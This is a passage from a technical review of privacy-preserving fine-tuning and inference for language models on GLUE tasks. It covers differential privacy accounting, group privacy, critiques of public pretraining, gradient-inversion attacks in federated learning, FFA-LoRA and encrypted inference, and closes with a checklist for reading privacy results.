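| *FIBER*, ε = 1 | 88.8 | 89.4 | 92.5 | 95.3 | 91.5 |
| Yu and colleagues, ε = 6.7, rerun | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| *FIBER*, ε = 6.7 | 89.7 | 90.1 | 93.7 | 96.0 | 92.4 |

The new optimizer leads the older scores by 3.2 points at ε = 1 and by 1.1 at ε = 6.7. The older ε = 1 scores come from the first, 16-bit experiments, while the older ε = 6.7 scores come from the improved rerun. This difference alone could explain why the lead is larger under stricter privacy. The lead over the next-best results in *FIBER* is about 0.6 points at both levels. A model trained at ε = 1 in 2026 did about as well as one trained at ε = 6.7 in 2021, which is progress if the runs are otherwise comparable.

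A small gap between private and ordinary training can also come from low accuracy in the ordinary run. *Differentially Private Bias-Term Fine-tuning of Foundation Models* (2022) compares full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base with training only its biases. On QNLI, going from no privacy to ε = 8 lowers accuracy by 3.5 points with full fine-tuning (91.4 to 87.9) and by about 0.3 with bias-only training (87.3 to 87.0). Full fine-tuning is more accurate both with and without privacy, so someone who compared only the gaps would choose the less accurate method.

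Some recent studies use settings that make their comparisons hard to interpret. For example, *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the batch size at 32 for every method, with ε = 4. DP-SGD usually works better with large batches, so this setting may handicap the competing methods even though it is the same for all of them.

Small generative models score much lower. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) tests whether GPT-2 should use the same matrix for reading and predicting words. Separate matrices, which suit ghost clipping better, reduced memory from 20.0 to 11.6 GB and raised private QNLI accuracy from 64.0% to 68.7%. DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, improved from 72.6% to 73.6%. Guessing gives about 50% on this task, and private RoBERTa-base models score in the high eighties. DistilGPT2's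 higher accuracy also suggests that GPT-2's training settings were far from ideal, so GPT-2's gain of almost five points may shrink or disappear with better tuning.

### Why these studies use only four tasks

Li and colleagues restricted their GLUE experiments to tasks with more than 10,000 training examples. That leaves MNLI, QQP, QNLI and SST-2, the same four that Yu's team used. CoLA, with 8,551 examples, falls just short of that threshold.

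Small datasets need more noise for the same guarantee. With batches of 2,000 and 20 passes through the data, Yu and colleagues needed a noise multiplier of 1.88 for MNLI at ε = 1, and 3.63 for SST-2, which has about a sixth as many examples. A batch of 2,000 would be 80% of RTE's training set. A developer who kept SST-2's sampling rate, noise multiplier and number of steps would have to cut the RTE batch to 74 examples. This gives the same ε at the same δ, but the noise in the average gradient is 27 times as large because it is divided by 74 instead of 2,000.

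The four tasks are therefore the easiest ones in GLUE to train privately. Their average is not a GLUE score, and it is weak evidence of how well private fine-tuning would work with a few thousand records. Yu and colleagues point out that extra training data may be hard to get where privacy is a concern. The selection does make small differences easier to measure, because three of the four tasks have development sets large enough to detect differences of less than a point.

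### What counts as one record?

The guarantees above protect one training example. Yu and colleagues define DP in terms of a single user's data, but they clip the gradient of each example, so protecting an example is the same as protecting a user only if every user contributes one example.

Most SST-2 training examples are phrases, so a film critic's sentence can influence the model through about ten clipped gradients instead of one. In MNLI, up to three examples share a premise. The 387 crowdworkers who wrote MNLI's hypotheses also contributed about 1,000 training examples each on average, so protection for a single example is much weaker than protection for a worker.

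A general rule converts protection for one record into protection for a group, as Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, explain. If each record has an (ε, δ) guarantee, a group of *k* records has a guarantee with

ε′ = *k*ε and δ′ = δ × [exp(*k*ε) − 1] / [exp(ε) − 1]

For an SST-2 sentence with ten phrases, ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001, this gives ε′ = 30 and

δ′ = 0.00001 × [exp(30) − 1] / [exp(3) − 1] ≈ 5,600,000

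Any algorithm satisfies the definition once δ′ reaches 1, even one that publishes the whole dataset, because probabilities never exceed 1. The rule therefore gives no privacy guarantee for the sentence. For three MNLI examples with the same premise, ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶ become ε′ = 9 and δ′ ≈ 0.0004. That is still a guarantee, though δ′ is about 170 times 1/*n*.

By this rule, a developer would have to train with ε = 0.3 and δ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ for each phrase to guarantee ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001 for a ten-phrase sentence.

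This calculation doesn't show that the sentence is exposed. Chua and colleagues note that tighter bounds exist for DP-SGD, and they used one in their experiments. But if a paper states only the guarantee for one example, readers have to work out any broader guarantee themselves.

A more direct solution is to have the algorithm protect the larger unit. Chua and colleagues describe a version of DP-SGD that samples users instead of records, averages each user's gradients and clips that average. The same method would work for SST-2 with source sentences in place of users. The training set would then have at most 6,920 units instead of 67,349, and by the argument about RTE, the noise in the average gradient would be about ten times as large.

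Protecting users can make a model much worse. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails, with up to ten messages per sender, using the tighter bound for groups. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 28.5 at ε = 8 and 19.5 without privacy. On book summaries, where each book was a unit, it was 27.0 at ε = 8 and 25.6 without privacy. Both tasks are text generation, so these results don't show how many points a model would lose on a GLUE task.

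### Is public text a fair test?

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object to the usual practice of pretraining on public web text and then fine-tuning privately, mainly because "public" text can be sensitive. For example, GPT-2 can complete the phone number of a real person who once put it in a document that ended up online. If a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on chat messages with a very strict DP guarantee, the model may still print that number, because the guarantee covers only the chat messages. Yu and colleagues had earlier addressed part of this objection by arguing that the pretrained models are already available, so any loss of privacy from their training data has already happened. Tramèr and colleagues answer that a new product can spread such information much further.

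Their objection to the benchmarks applies more directly to GLUE. If a model was pretrained on web text, fine-tuning it on more web text may require little private learning, because it has already seen so much similar material. Pretraining can contribute a lot in image recognition, where private training from scratch had reached about 39% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8, while a model pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

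A hospital's notes are likely to be much less familiar to the model than GLUE's public sentences, so a loss of two points on MNLI may understate the loss on the notes. Tramèr and colleagues stress that removing duplicates wouldn't solve this problem, because it comes from the similarity between the benchmark's text and the pretraining text.

They also point out that a model which solves a task without any private examples does so with ε = 0. In Min and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI without fine-tuning, more than RoBERTa-large scored after private training. GPT-4o may have seen MNLI's examples in pretraining, and its users have to send their text to a server. Still, the comparison suggests that GLUE privacy studies should include the accuracy of the best model available before any private training as a baseline. If that model already scores 88% and private fine-tuning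 raises it to 89%, the private data contributed one point.

The strongest reply is that the recipe also seems to work on specialised data. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a review of the field, describes the performance drops for privately fine-tuned language models as modest. In a later version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments on chest X-rays in which private fine-tuning came close to the best non-private results. They consider this evidence that public pretraining can help with sensitive tasks, but note that the experiments covered only a few datasets and did not include a comparison with private training from scratch.

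GLUE can still be useful for comparing two private methods that start from the same model, since both benefit from the same pretraining. The method that does better on GLUE may also do better on medical notes, but someone would have to test that on such data. Tramèr and colleagues suggest using medical records, emails and user reviews that their owners have released for research.

### What shared updates reveal

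In federated learning, each data owner (called a client) trains a copy of the model and sends only the weight changes to a server, which averages them across clients. The text stays with its owner, but the weight changes can reveal it.

*LAMP* (2022) describes an attack on a client that shares a gradient. The attacker knows the model and looks for a text that would produce the same gradient, first by adjusting the numerical representations of the words and then by reordering the words. GPT-2 is used to score how natural each order sounds in English. One test uses BERT-base and 100 random CoLA sentences, each with its own gradient. Since many CoLA sentences are not acceptable English, favoring natural word order may sometimes lead to the wrong text.

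*DAGER* (2024) takes a more exact approach, using the fact that the gradient of a linear layer is a combination of the vectors that entered it. The attacker can therefore test every word piece in the vocabulary against the first layer's gradient, then test sequences of the matching pieces against the second layer's. Short sentences such as those in CoLA and SST-2 are probably easier targets than long documents, because they have fewer possible sequences. But recovering them is enough to show that keeping text on the client's computer does not make it private.

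Clients can protect themselves by clipping their gradients and adding noise before they send anything. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, found that LoRA copes badly with this. LoRA's change to a weight matrix is a product *BA*. If the client adds noise *ξ* to both factors, the result is

(*B* + *ξ_B*)(*A* + *ξ_A*) = *BA* + *ξ_B A* + *B ξ_A* + *ξ_B ξ_A*

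so one noise term multiplies another. Averaging causes an error too. Suppose each factor is a single number, and one client has *B* = 1 and *A* = 3 while the other has *B* = 3 and *A* = 1. Both products are 3, but a server that averages the factors separately gets 2 × 2 = 4.

Their solution, FFA-LoRA, freezes *A* at its random starting values and trains only *B*. This removes both problems and halves the data to send. They tested it on RoBERTa-large with three clients, deliberately dividing the labels unequally among them. The table gives mean accuracy over 20 runs.

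| Task | LoRA, ε = 6 | FFA-LoRA, ε = 6 | LoRA, ε = 1 | FFA-LoRA, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 39.5 | 78.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 |
| SST-2 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 92.5 |
| QQP | 82.1 | 83.3 | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| QNLI | 85.0 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 81.5 |

At ε = 6, FFA-LoRA leads LoRA by 10.7 points on average, and MNLI accounts for more than 90% of the lead. On the other three tasks, the average gap is 1.2 points. LoRA's MNLI scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14 points at ε = 6 and 11 even without privacy, so many runs probably failed. MNLI had the most uneven split of labels. Yu's team trained LoRA on MNLI with similar values of ε when all the data were in one place, so DP noise alone doesn't explain the failures.

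Sun and colleagues used δ = 10⁻⁵ for every task. For MNLI and QQP, this is above 1/*n* even if *n* counts only the third of the examples that each client holds, so the privacy guarantees on those tasks are weaker than their ε values suggest.

Other studies disagree about how well FFA-LoRA works. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) reports that it did not beat ordinary LoRA on Reddit posts or an image dataset, with or without privacy. The server clipped the updates in those experiments, so the clients had to trust it, whereas FFA-LoRA's inventors designed it for clients that don't trust the server. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) introduces another variant, LA-LoRA, and tests it on RoBERTa-base with ε between 1 and 3. LA-LoRA beat FFA-LoRA on QNLI by 3.7 points at one privacy level and 1.9 at another, and its reported lead on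 MNLI and QQP was 1.3 points. These tasks are large enough that the choice of test examples is unlikely to explain the gaps, but the gaps could still depend on the learning rates or on how the data is divided among the clients.

### Hiding the query from the server

With encrypted inference, a user can get a prediction without showing the text to the server, and the server's owner doesn't have to hand over the model. One technique is secure multiparty computation (MPC). The user splits each number *x* into two random-looking parts that add up to *x*, and gives one part to the server. The server splits its own numbers in the same way. Each side can add numbers by working on its own parts, but to multiply they have to communicate:

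1. They start with parts of three random numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, where *c* = *ab*.
2. To multiply *x* by *y*, they reveal to each other only *u* = *x* − *a* and *v* = *y* − *b*. The random numbers hide *x* and *y*.
3. Each side computes its part of *c* + *ub* + *va* + *uv*, which equals *xy*.

For example, if *x* = 6, *y* = 7, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, then *u* and *v* are both 4, and 6 + 12 + 8 + 16 = 42.

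Running a language model takes an enormous number of these exchanges. In *MPCFormer*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2022) found that BERT-base took 59 seconds to process one text of 512 word pieces, compared with less than a second normally. Communication took 79% of that time. The slowest part was softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions, because it involves exponentials and comparisons.

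MPCFormer replaced softmax with a ratio of squares, (*xᵢ* + *c*)² / Σ(*xⱼ* + *c*)², where *c* is a constant, and another slow function with 0.125*x*² + 0.25*x* + 0.5. It then trained the altered model to imitate the original. Under MPC, the altered model ran 2.2 times as fast as the original on GLUE texts. It averaged 80.3 over eight tasks, compared with 82.8 for the original. Without the imitation step, the average fell to 60.9.

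Most of the 2.5-point loss comes from STS-B, which fell from 89.1 to 80.3, and CoLA, which fell from 57.8 to 52.6. QNLI and SST-2 lost 1.1 points each, and MNLI lost nothing. A study that used only the four large tasks would not have shown most of this loss.

*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines MPC with homomorphic encryption, which lets the server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The server handles the large matrix multiplications this way, and the two sides use MPC for functions such as softmax. For one text of 128 word pieces, BERT-base takes 2.1 minutes on a fast local network and 8.9 minutes on a slow long-distance one. It normally takes 4.5 milliseconds, so even the faster run takes about 28,000 times as long. The two sides also exchange more than 2 GB of data.

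| Task | Development examples | Standard BERT-base | Encrypted | Net loss in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 872 | 92.4 | 91.8 | about 6 |
| MRPC, accuracy | 408 | 87.7 | 86.8 | 4 |
| RTE | 277 | 72.6 | 70.0 | 7 |

Zhu and colleagues describe this as near-plaintext accuracy. The measured losses are small, but these development sets have too few examples to rule out a loss of several points. The comparison also leaves out CoLA and STS-B, where MPCFormer's scores fell most. Running time is probably one reason for the choice of tasks. At 2.1 minutes per text, RTE's development set takes about 10 hours and MNLI's matched set would take two weeks.

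The researchers also ran the altered model without encryption to separate the two sources of error. On RTE, the encrypted version scored 0.6 points higher than the unencrypted one. Encryption shouldn't improve a model, so this difference is noise. A more sensitive check would count how often the two versions give different answers, because accuracy can stay the same when gains and losses cancel out.

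Both systems assume that the user and the server follow the protocol and only try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. The guarantee does not cover a server that deliberately deviates from the protocol. If the owner is willing to share the model, running one as small as BERT-base on the user's own computer is much faster.

### A checklist for reading privacy results

- Who is the attacker? It could be someone who has the finished model, the server that collects updates, another client or the operator who receives queries.
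- What are ε and δ, and is δ well below 1/*n*? Two values of ε are comparable only with the same δ, the same protected unit and similar accounting methods.
- How many examples can come from one person or source text? If the answer is more than one, look for a guarantee that covers all of them.
- Does ε cover every use of the private data? It normally covers one training run, although the developers may have tried many settings on the same data. *DP-SelFT* (2026) sets aside ε = 0.3 of its budget for making synthetic data, which is the kind of accounting to look for.
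- Did the researchers run the same model and method without privacy, and tune both versions? Compare the private scores themselves as well as the gaps.
- How well does the pretrained model do with no private examples at all?
- Are there results on small tasks, or on text unlike the pretraining data?
- For federated training, how many clients were there, and how unevenly did they share the labels?
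- For encrypted inference, how long does one query take, at what text length and on what network? How many answers changed?
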